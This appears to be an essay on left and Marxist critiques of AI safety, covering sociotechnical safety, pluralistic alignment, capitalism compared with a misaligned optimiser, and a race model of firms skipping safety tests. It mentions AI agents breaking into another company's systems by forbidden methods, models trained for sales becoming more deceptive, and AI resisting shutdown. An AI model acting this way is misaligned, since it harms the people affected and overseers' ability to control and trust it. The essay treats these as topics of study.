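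Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked this question in the title of a 2023 article in Science, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" They opposed a narrowly technical approach, according to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, and called for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A blog from the Edinburgh Futures Institute makes the same case with the example of engineers whose deep but narrow expertise led them to make wrong assumptions about male and female bodies and build cars that killed women at much higher rates. In the picket-line case, a sociotechnical researcher would ask who hired the raters, whether any had ever been on strike, and whether the worker's employer supplied the chatbot.

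Lazar then helped organise a workshop at Stanford in November 2023 that, according to Stanford HAI (2024), brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. In its account of the workshop, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society says that much work on AI safety notably omits community advocacy groups. The Center also asks how people could stay involved with the rules that guide training, as citizens do with a constitution when they go to court or break the law in protest.

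Some critics objected to the broader meaning of safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called it an absurd confusion to put threats to civilisation and the diversity of generated images under one heading. Using one word for both does make it harder to tell which problem a law is meant to solve. But Lazar and Nelson's argument concerns the institutions that run AI systems as well as which harms count. If a system's safety depends on those institutions, this applies to the risk of extinction as well as to bias.

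Some safety researchers agree. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) tells colleagues that no technical field, including technical alignment, is sure to help humanity however others apply it. The safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes research that treats AI as part of larger social systems.

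Marxist critics want to change who makes the decisions, which broader research alone would not do. Starting from the pause letter, Marxist scholars in 2024 faulted the letter for treating AI as if it had a will of its own, assuming that its development has escaped human control, and expecting better algorithms and ethical principles to fix this. They argue that a few people do control AI. Just as Henry Ford deliberately sped up his factories, Saudi Arabia's crown prince is deliberately speeding up the construction of cities run by AI. The workers who label training data and the citizens whose posts are used to train the models have no comparable say. The scholars therefore want public participation, including the power to refuse. They cite San Francisco, where protests in 2022 stopped the police from deploying armed robots.

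The Marxist scholars' argument conflates two meanings of "out of control". The phrase can mean that nobody steers an industry, or that a machine does what its makers do not want. Ford's decisions show that people steer industries, but not whether a product will do what its owner wants. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 used methods that people had forbidden, even though OpenAI was fully in charge of its own business. The scholars themselves accept that engineers do not fully understand the language models they build. They make a good case that alignment is a political problem, but not that it is no longer a technical one.

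Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, examines the politics of the model itself. He uses the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, a ruling class's power to make its own outlook pass for common sense. He argues that for-profit companies will align their models with that outlook and that users will mistake the result for neutrality. He also compares wartime propaganda posters with training a model on pairs of approved and rejected answers.

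Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2, a small early model, on Trotskyist texts and measured how far apart it placed certain words in its internal map of meanings. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while that between "communism" and "authoritarianism" grew from 1,523 to 5,345. He acknowledges that he cherry-picked the words. The result suggests that partisan text can shift a model's associations, but not that commercial developers shift theirs towards capital. His other tests use commercial models as judges, and he concedes that these tests can only detect departures from whatever bias the judges share, which is the bias his theory is about.

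Surveys of people offer an independent way to check whose values a model expresses. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared PaLM, a Google model from 2022, with national answers to the World Values Survey. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands, which doesn't match the official outlook of a Californian company. A model may express different groups' values on different questions, and anyone who argues that it expresses a single ruling ideology would have to explain why.

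### Obedience first, values later

Safety researchers most often reply that getting an AI to follow anyone's intentions is a separate problem, and comes first. In a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, Collin Burns and his co-authors at OpenAI wrote that there is "No need to solve human values" before making a superhuman model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. A workers' cooperative that owned such a model would need it to follow instructions as much as a corporation would.

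This problem exists even where nobody disputes the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, and even the later GPT-5.4 Thinking complied only 87 per cent of the time. Some of that rise was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained.

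The reply refutes the claim that better algorithms have nothing to contribute, but it does not answer whose values an AI should serve. Its timetable is also doubtful, because companies release models before the philosophy is settled, and the worker at the picket line already gets an answer from them. Technical success would also raise the political stakes, since a perfectly obedient machine would serve whoever controls it, and a few firms currently have that control.

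In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. He questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part now and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which suits moral theories such as utilitarianism, under which people should maximise some good. It suits rights much less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would produce more of that good. The choice of method may therefore favour some values before anyone has openly chosen between them.

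Gabriel also gives a better argument than Kronlund-Drouault for distrusting what people say they prefer. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. An AI that learned from their choices would act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". In the picket-line case, some raters may dislike advice to support a strike because they have never seen one succeed, and counting their votes more accurately would not correct for that.

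Gabriel argues that because people hold many reasonable moral views, the task is to find fair principles they could endorse despite their differences, rather than to have experts decide what is truly right. In a later chapter, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi add that most technical work deals with one person and one machine, and that researchers must also think about alignment with whole societies.

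Gabriel asked who has the right to choose an AI's principles three years before Lazar and Nelson published their article. This answers the charge that people in the field cannot see the political question. However, his answer describes a fair procedure without obliging any company to follow it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that identifying a normative part of the problem does not show how to decide which values should guide a system. He thinks the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". In his view, answering it requires permanent institutions in which the people a system affects can contest its objectives, and technical work is necessary but not sufficient.

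### Plural values and public input

Other researchers have tried to build disagreement into the models themselves. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey this work up to October 2026 and distinguish three aims, which would produce different chatbots at the picket line:

- Overton pluralism: the model covers the range of views that people actually hold, so it would present both the case for crossing and the case against.
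- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective the user names, such as a trade unionist's.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people choose it, so 60 users in 100 would get A and 40 would get B.

All three preserve minority views that ordinary training might erase, so they address the part of the objection about hidden majorities. But someone still has to choose whose views to include. Wu and Bodhwani show how much that choice matters with an example of two equal-sized groups, where 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second prefer a given answer. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent exactly.

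Wu and Bodhwani found 70 relevant works, of which only 29 stated both a pluralist aim and a real group of people to measure it against. Only four of those 29 dealt with whether a model covers the range of people's views, and all four treated the population as a single whole. Researchers did not check in any of them whether a model covers the views held within a particular country or social group, the test a critic concerned with class or race would want most.

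The experiments in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) support the worry about single winners, indicating that choosing one best answer can conceal others that raters also find acceptable. However, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that users see one answer at a time, in a conversation shaped by what they have already said. A model could therefore express a wide range of views across all its users and still tell each of them what they want to hear, encouraging both the striker and the strike-breaker.

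Better voting rules help only in part. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one provides enough information about the different types of rater to serve aims other than the usual one, such as favouring answers with broad appeal. They also describe a method that uses no single score and looks for the mix of answers that does best against any rival mix. But if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the method always chooses that answer. In the picket line case, A would always win and the 40 would get nothing. Researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to identify such consequences, but people still have to decide which of them they can accept.

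OpenAI has begun to ask the public how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. The company also had a model rank the answers according to its Model Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories, which are among the subjects where people's values differ most.

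The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these as a public data set in *CoVal*. The full version has around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts and keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, it includes one criterion requiring the model to take a clear side and another requiring it to present arguments for and against. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, and it omits the requirement to take a clear side. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

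They then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. With both the core and full versions of the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The core version's similar accuracy is only weak support for using the shorter list, because leaving out a minority barely affects how well a list predicts the preferences of the whole group.

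Written criteria address one complaint, because outsiders can read them and argue about them, which they cannot do with a reward model's scores. But the company keeps the power to act on them. OpenAI's staff adopted some of the changes that the 2025 exercise suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. The staff did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and participants had no vote on the outcome.

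## Is capitalism itself the misaligned system?

OpenAI's staff decide which of the public's suggestions to adopt, but the company has to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Many on the left conclude that its models will end up serving profit whoever writes the rules. Some go further and say that capitalism is itself a powerful system with the wrong goal, and that it has been running much of the world for two centuries. Safety writers have often heard this argument. In 2017 Scott Alexander, who had emphasized the same comparison in 2014, complained of "constant hot takes" asking whether the real superintelligent AI was capitalism.

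### The comparison, part by part

The best-known version of the comparison is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017). It starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggests that technologists find it plausible because they already see their own companies behave this way, trying to grow exponentially until no competitor is left. Like any adult, the people who run a corporation can step back and ask whether a plan is a good idea, but the market does not reward them for doing so.

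The idea had already appeared in a 2013 blog post, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. The post suggested that the pursuit of profit had long been close but not identical to the pursuit of human welfare, and that the gap began to matter once companies could reshape the planet to suit themselves.

| Part | Misaligned AI | Capitalist economy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whatever its training rewards | Profit |
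| Optimiser | Training and search, which keep whatever raises the score | Competition, which ruins firms that give up profit for something else |
| Side effects | Damage to anything the score leaves out | External costs, such as pollution, which fall on people outside the sale |
| Resistance to being switched off | A system that is off cannot reach its goal | Firms lobby and threaten to leave, and people depend on them for wages and pensions |

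Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", named after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", is mostly about the optimiser. He imagines a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers better but would have to raise his prices to do so, and cheaper rivals would then put him out of business. Those rivals may be just as kind and in the same position. Under enough competition, firms give up every value they can exchange for an advantage, even if nobody in the industry is greedy. Alexander finds the same trap in arms races, in scientific publishing and among rats on a crowded island, so he treats capitalism as one case of a wider problem.

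The comparison is weakest on the last row. Corporations consist of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or talk to journalists. Governments have broken up monopolies such as Standard Oil and banned profitable products such as leaded petrol, and Russia and China each abolished most private ownership of industry in the twentieth century. A superintelligent machine would presumably be harder to stop. However, the machine's resistance to being stopped could combine with its owners' resistance. Garrison Lovely's 2024 cover story for Jacobin points out that an AI capable of threatening humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence. Its owners would then have a strong reason to keep it running, whether or not the machine itself aimed to keep running.

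### What the likeness can prove

Chiang accepts that the people who fear superintelligence are sincere, but he denies that the threat is real. He thinks they have unconsciously made "a devil in their own image". Alexander answered him in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He says a fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that stars are the real power plants and that engineers will never build one. As a psychiatrist, he distrusts diagnoses of projection by people who barely know the patient. He also points out that the idea that superintelligence is dangerous began outside Silicon Valley, which took it up later.

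His more useful point is that corporations and future AI systems should resemble each other because both are "non-human optimizers". Facebook's staff know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This illustrates the third step in Häggström's argument, that a system can represent human values accurately and still pursue something else. Anyone who believes that corporations behave like this should find the extinction argument easier to accept. Lovely is not reassured when friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, and he makes the same point about them.

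Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. They are partly right, because Chiang says he worries far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. But he does make one direct argument against fearing superintelligence: it is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems. As commenters on *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* replied, not knowing what form a machine will take is no reason to think most forms are safe, and a harmless machine in one laboratory does not stop a dangerous one in another.

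Chiang later made a fuller case in the New Yorker. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that he argued against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves. If he is right, progress will be slower, but none of Häggström's five steps requires an explosion.

### A race between two firms

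An invented example shows how competition alone can lead firms to skip precautions. Two firms are racing to build a powerful AI, and the first to finish wins a market worth 100. Careful testing takes time. If both firms test, or neither does, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one tests, the other has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A winner that skipped its tests has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which case it earns nothing, while a winner that tested causes no disaster.

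If one firm skips testing and its rival doesn't, the firm that skips can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and the rival can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10. If both skip testing, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

| Expected earnings of one firm | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 10 |
| Firm skips | 72 | 40 |

Each firm does better by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and expect 40 each, though they could have had 50 each with no risk to anybody.

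The example so far assumes that the owners lose only their earnings in a disaster and that other people bear the rest of the harm. But extinction would kill the owners too. Suppose they value the loss of their lives at 500.

| Expected result for one firm | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | −80 |
| Firm skips | −18 | −60 |

A firm now does best to test if it expects its rival to test, and to skip testing if it expects its rival to skip. A firm that tested alone would lose the market to its rival and cut the risk of disaster only from 20 to 18 per cent, so two owners who both fear disaster can still go on racing.

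*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies to "Meditations on Moloch" that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. The example partly supports this. If the rest of the world would lose 10,000 in a disaster, and each firm gives that loss a weight of 5 per cent, each has 500 more to lose, so the second table applies even to owners who would survive. That little decency is enough to keep both firms testing once they have started, but not to get them to start, because each still has to be confident that the other will test.

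### Capital as self-expanding value

Marx's theory explains why a particular kind of competition has no natural end. A baker who sells bread to buy shoes goes from a commodity to money to another commodity, which Marx wrote as C–M–C. The exchange is over when she has her shoes. An investor starts with money, buys materials and hires people, sells what they produce and ends with more money. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′, where M′ is larger than M. The second sequence has no natural stopping point, because £110 is as good a starting point as £100 was. Marx therefore defined capital as value that expands itself, and treated individual capitalists as the people who carry out that expansion. On this account, the limitless growth that Chiang blames on billionaires' attitudes would continue even if modest people replaced them.

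In the traditional Marxist view, the increase comes from labour, because a machine only passes on its own value. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* gives the example of a restaurant oven, whose value workers transfer bit by bit to the meals they cook in it. If the oven costs £10,000 and lasts for 100,000 meals, it contributes 10p to each. Workers, however, can produce more value in a day than their employer pays them for it. The employer keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value.

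Competition pushes firms to replace the workers who produce this surplus. Suppose a firm spends £50 on machines and materials and £50 on wages, and its workers produce £50 of surplus value. Its rate of profit is 50 per cent. It then automates, spending £150 on machines and materials and £25 on wages, and the remaining workers produce £25 of surplus value. The first firm to do this gains because it produces more cheaply than its rivals and can still sell at the old price. Once its rivals have all copied it, every firm earns £25 on £175, or about 14 per cent, and if they replaced all their workers, there would be no surplus value.

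If this theory is right, capital cannot do without people, and a superintelligence that did all the work would bring capitalism to an end.

### Could capital do without people?

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, question that conclusion. They describe AI as "the power of autonomous capital", and take their title from a remark in Marx's early manuscripts that an inhuman power finally rules over everything. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, explains that the book disagrees with two groups on the left. One group, which includes the writer Astra Taylor, stresses the badly paid people hidden behind supposedly automatic systems, and *Inhuman Power* argues that it underestimates the technology. The other expects automation to deliver plenty once workers take it over, which the book thinks underestimates how thoroughly capitalism has shaped the technology.

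Their boldest chapter asks whether a machine could ever count as a worker. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed summary of the book, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Marx reserved labour for human beings because they imagine and plan what they make, while animals and machines do not.
2. That boundary is less clear than he thought. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that people would have called creative if a person had made them.
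3. Playing Go well is still not labour, because human labour is general and a person can turn to almost any task. An artificial general intelligence could do that too.
4. Even so, it would create value only within the right social relations. Marx's worker is free to sell her labour and has no other way to live. A machine that had to buy its own electricity and computing power could be in the same position, and would have to work for a wage.

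If all four steps hold, capitalism could continue with machines as its workers. People would become a surplus population, or in the book's words, "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

Other Marxists reject the premise that developers might reach general intelligence by building ever larger systems. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, dismisses this claim as propaganda and treats AI as a new episode in the conflict between living labour and the "dead" labour stored in machines.

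Non-Marxist economists mostly reject the labour theory of value, and would expect the owners of a fully automated factory to keep profiting as long as chips, energy or land remained scarce. This dispute hardly matters for human survival, because value in Marx's sense is a relation between people in a market, and whether an automated mine produces any doesn't affect how much ore it can dig or whose land it digs up. Traditional Marxists can therefore argue that a fully automated economy would no longer be capitalist, but they can't conclude from this that it would need people or spare them.

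Alexander reached a similar picture from the other direction. In "Meditations on Moloch" he observes that a coffee plantation has to treat its customers and workers tolerably only because it needs them, and that it no longer needs workers once a robot can pick the coffee. In "Ascended Economy?" he describes a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, until software also owns the shares and the only customers are other automated companies. He also imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, which could trade with each other forever without serving anybody.

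Alexander then argues against himself. People start companies to sell things to other people, and every chain of ownership ends with human shareholders, so an economy without humans could arise only by accident. He also expects superintelligence to come out of a laboratory before such an economy can form. His *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a milder possibility, from another writer's essay, in which people survive and keep their shares. AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. A family a thousand times richer than its neighbour would remain so permanently.

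Alexander sees an economy without people as a malfunction, whereas Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff think it would complete something capital has been doing since the first factories. Work on gradual disempowerment has since brought the safety community somewhat closer to their view.

### Automation and the division of labour

In *Vectors for Workers* (2025), Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher in Venice, asks where the designs of machines come from. He traces an answer to Adam Smith, who thought people invented machines largely by imitating how workers had already divided up their tasks. The mathematician Charles Babbage developed this idea in 1832. In his account, managers split a job into simple steps, somebody makes a tool for each step, and a machine joins the tools together under one source of power. Splitting the job also lets an employer pay for exactly the skill each step needs,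 instead of paying a master craftsman to do all of them.

Babbage applied the same idea to thought. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithm tables among people who each did a small part of the arithmetic. Babbage designed the Difference Engine to carry out de Prony's procedure by machine. Pasquinelli writes that computation began "as the automation of the division of mental labour". Image generators fit his theory well. Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023) observes that they reproduce the way a client commissions an artist, by taking a short description and returning a picture.

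Applied to superintelligence, this labour theory implies that what looks like an alien mind is largely the knowledge of many workers, which companies have collected and now own. It also implies that machines could have been different. Pasquinelli suggests that fair pay, useful goods and sustainability might drive automation in another kind of economy, instead of profit and the control of labour as they do now.

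The theory is persuasive about where machines come from, but a machine's origins do not limit what it can do. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, became the world's best Go player in days by playing only against itself. Whatever it owed to human organisation, it did not learn its moves from human players. Pasquinelli's claim that automation arrives where labour is expensive and resists also fits AI only in part. Programmers, who were among the first office workers whose jobs AI changed, are expensive, but few belong to unions.

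### An economy of enough

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) bring the comparison into environmental economics in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Unlike many left critics, they take the danger of extinction seriously, and they argue that AI built inside an economy misaligned with human welfare will probably be misaligned too. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to stop pursuing a higher gross domestic product (GDP) and aim to provide enough for everyone within ecological limits.

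Their weakest step is the claim that developing general AI in a growth economy means "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Engineers reward models for completing tasks and for answers that raters like, not for raising GDP. Capitalism could more believably shape AI through the market for the models themselves. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, links Alexander's essay to a paper by El and Zou, who found that language models trained to win over simulated customers and voters also became more deceptive. A company that rewards its models for sales could make them more deceptive without anyone asking for deception.

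O'Neill and colleagues recommend replacing optimisation with "satisficing", or aiming for a good enough result. This is a sensible rule for an economy, but it is less safe for a machine than it sounds. Bostrom had considered an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely sure of its count, so it might keep gathering resources to check. Other proposals in the article address the danger more directly. O'Neill and colleagues would favour AI tools over AI agents that act on their own. They would also cap resource use, because when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of using less. A capitalist government could adopt either measure, and a cap on electricity would presumably slow the training of large models as well.

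### Rules, treaties and social ownership

People who blame competition want rules that bind every competitor, while those who blame private capital want different owners. The publisher's description of the book by Dyer-Witheford and colleagues calls AI "an ultimate weapon for capital", and they conclude that workers should expropriate AI capital and run it collectively, with much shorter working hours.

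Either remedy would end the race in the first table above. A fine of more than 30 for skipping tests would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. A single owner of both firms would also test, because it would expect 100 with tests and 80 without them. But a private monopolist would make the same calculation, so public ownership would end this race only because it merges the firms.

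Public ownership matters when precautions are costly and the harm falls on others. Suppose the tests cost 25 and a disaster would do 200 of damage to the public. A private monopolist expects a net gain of 75 if it tests and 80 if it does not, so it skips the tests. A public owner that counts the damage expects 75 with tests and 40 without, so it tests. Courts could push the private firm to the same decision by making it pay for any damage. That may be enough for ordinary accidents, but it would not work for extinction because no court would be left to enforce payment.

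However, no national law or change of owner binds a rival state. Lovely's cover story presents the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". He writes that a compliant general AI would be the worker capitalists dream of, because it would need no wages and pose no risk of unionizing. Effective altruists who read the story objected that the Soviet Union had no capitalists and still built nuclear and biological weapons, and that the Chinese state drives much of China's AI industry today.

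The Soviet record counts against the safety community's remedy as well. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which the treaty gave nobody the power to inspect. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The state owned the laboratory but, in the terms of the race example, did not count the damage to the public. The people who lived nearby had no way to find out what the laboratory did.

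Marxists have two replies. One is that the Soviet Union raced because capitalist powers threatened it. That explains much, but not the Soviet Union's rivalry with China, which tested its own bomb in 1964 after Moscow had withdrawn its help, and fought Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969. The other is that the Soviet Union was never socialist, since a state that competes with other states has to exploit its workers much as a firm does. This reply is more consistent, but it gives up the claim that private ownership causes the problem. If every state under military pressure counts as capitalist, then abolishing capitalism requires ending competition between states, and the closest substitute until then is a treaty with inspections. The warning in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", applies to a workers' state as well.

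Lovely has a better answer, which is that governments have more reasons to hesitate than companies do. A company can keep the profit and pass the risk on to society, while a government also has to think about unrest, unemployment and its own survival. He notes that the leading laboratories are all companies. An effective altruist who commented on his story agreed that private owners have a stronger motive than officials to accumulate computing power, because they keep the returns, but thought this was mostly a point in capitalism's favour. The economic system may therefore affect the speed of the race even if it doesn't determine whether a race happens.

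### Is there time?

The most practical objection is that nobody can abolish capitalism before general AI arrives. O'Neill and colleagues themselves report that the median forecast for the first general AI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2062, as of 2020, to 2032, as of April 2026. Replacing the US economic system by then would require a revolution that no sizeable party is preparing. If the danger is that close, safety measures that depend on achieving socialism first would come too late.

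The left's analysis can be right even if it offers no quick remedy. Berkey's warning to effective altruists against dismissing projects with long odds applies here too. The safety community's own remedy, a ban on superintelligence, would also be hard to achieve. It would need the agreement of the American and Chinese governments, and companies with a great deal to lose would spend heavily to prevent it.

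The objection is also much weaker against taking over one industry than against abolishing capitalism. Britain's Labour government nationalised the coal mines within eighteen months of winning the 1945 election, and the United States took control of its railways in December 1917, less than nine months after entering the First World War. A government that owned its country's AI laboratories could sign an agreement to slow down and carry it out without having to overcome the companies' resistance. It could also decide to build AI faster for its army, and no private owner could refuse.

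## What do AI safety writers make of left scholarship?

Scott Alexander argued in a 2014 blog post, *Book Review: Singer on Marx*, that Marx had refused to ask the kind of question that public ownership of AI laboratories would raise, such as what a government would do with them once it owned them. The post drew 235 comments, and LessWrong users quoted it in later threads about superintelligence. Alexander had read a couple of Marx's works at college, but he based the post on a short introduction by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essays on poverty inspired effective altruism.

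### Marx as the rationalists read him

Singer's book convinced Alexander that Marx had deliberately left out the details of a communist economy. Alexander had always assumed that Marx just never got round to them. On this reading, Marx thought it wrong in principle to plan a communist economy, because history would produce one when capitalism was gone. Marx also denied that people have a fixed nature, so he saw no need to ask what happens when somebody wants more than their share. Alexander came away with much more sympathy for the communist dictators and their secret police, because they, unlike Marx, had to answer that question.

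One passage in Singer impressed Alexander. Singer imagines 50,000 commuters who each prefer driving to waiting for a bus. The road jams, and ten miles takes an hour. If everybody took the bus, the trip would take twenty minutes, but a single driver who switches ends up in the same jam on a bus. The commuters all choose freely and get a result none of them wants. Alexander wrote that he had spent about fifteen years looking for this insight, which he had just set out in "Meditations on Moloch". He doubted that Marx had it, though, since Singer had to make up the commuters instead of quoting an example from Marx. John Stuart Mill had explained the principle some twenty years before *Capital*, using the example of workers who would all gain from a nine-hour day but could get it only if a law bound every one of them.

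Marx did have an example. *Capital* reports that in 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law on children's working hours because competition prevented any of them from cutting the hours alone. Their situation is nearly the same as that of the clothing manufacturer in "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander's charge about planning is also too strong. Although Marx refused to draw up detailed plans for a future society, in 1875 he sketched how a communist society would divide its product. It would set some aside for new machinery, schools and the sick, and pay workers for their hours with certificates. Alexander is right that Marx said very little about how people would settle their disputes.

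Alexander's best objection is about cooperation. He thinks Marx assumed it would happen by itself once the capitalists were gone, when it is "just as hard to produce as linen or armaments". Free riders and arms races would persist without private property, so he challenged Marxists to design a system that handles them better than capitalism does. Some had already begun, including the economist John Roemer. His *A Future for Socialism* (1994) proposed giving every adult coupons to buy company shares, which nobody could sell for cash or leave to their children. Under this scheme, which no country has tried, firms would still compete but great fortunes could not build up.

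LessWrong users have occasionally discussed Marx, and not always to mock him. One restated his theory in the forum's own terms, describing investors' portfolios as little AIs that use human minds to find the next return, and that die or merge if they do badly. Another user replied that Marxists seemed to be describing Moloch, but had wrongly tied it to one economic system and expected it to disappear with that system. This user thought a single friendly superintelligence might be the cure, and said communists had hoped a central government could do that job but forgot that people would fight over who led it.

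People would presumably fight over a friendly superintelligence too. Alexander ended "Meditations on Moloch" by hoping for a machine that would defeat Moloch on humanity's behalf, so the rationalists had their own version of the faith they criticised in Marx. The main difference is that Marx, as Alexander reads him, expected things to come right after the revolution without much design, while the safety community expects a superintelligence to go wrong unless somebody designs it correctly beforehand.

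In another thread, users compared Marx's hopes for automation with present ones. One was surprised by how much his utopia relied on extrapolating from the machines of his day. Another thought Marx had overestimated what machines could do for central planning in the twentieth century. This criticism is milder than Alexander's because it allows that better machines might do more.

Another user regretted that few left-wing economic thinkers had taken up Yudkowsky's ideas, because Marx's theory of history seemed to suit them well. In that theory, a form of society rises while it helps productive power grow and falls once it hinders that growth. If machines come to supply most of that power, the society that suits them best may have little use for people. The user suspected that LessWrong's sympathy for capitalism had kept such thinkers away. Someone replied that the left was to blame, because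 merely explaining supply and demand there makes a person sound right-wing. This may be true of the people the commenter had met, but it is an odd claim about the left as a tradition, since its main book is a treatise on economics. Most effective altruists lean left, according to their own surveys, but few use socialist theory in their work.

### Häggström's complaint

Olle Häggström's 2024 essay is the most considered reading of the critics by a safety writer, though it concerns AI ethics and hardly touches on Marxism. Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists, although he had expected to describe them as mutual. Safety researchers almost never complained to him about the ethicists' work, only about their insistence that talk of extinction was harmful and should stop. He also cites a review by Erich Grunewald, which found that AI ethics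 gained attention and resources during 2023, after the open letters on extinction. As Häggström notes, other things happened in AI that year, so the letters may not have caused the gains.

He then guesses at why ethicists dismiss the risk, and calls this the most speculative part of the essay. Some began their talks by dismissing the *Terminator* films to seem sensible, and may have come to believe what they first said as a joke. Many, he suggests, see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, a view with no obvious place for a catastrophe that kills everyone alike. Finally, he blames safety writers, himself included, for appealing so often to people living thousands of years from now that the danger sounded remote, when they could have said that AI might kill their readers within years.

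The guess about ideology is weak. Like Ted Chiang's diagnosis of the technologists, it does little to settle whether the danger is real. It also predicts people's views badly. Sanders and Leigh Phillips both see politics as class struggle, yet both take the danger seriously.

Häggström also complains that the critics offer no way forward. When an interviewer asked Émile Torres what humanity should do now, Torres answered that time was short and that little remained except "pointing the finger" at those responsible, whom Torres named as capitalism and the TESCREAL movement. Häggström calls this defeatism. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton but stopping just before he said that bias and discrimination need urgent action.

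Commenters on Alexander's post *Singer on Marx* had already argued over whether a diagnosis without a remedy is worth much. The first wrote that Marxist theory was great at describing social problems and terrible at solving them. Another doubted that a description could be great if it didn't help solve the problem, since in numerical optimisation nearly all the cleverness goes into stating a problem so that good solutions become obvious. A third pointed to the halting problem (deciding in advance whether any given program will ever stop), which is easy to state but which no program can solve.

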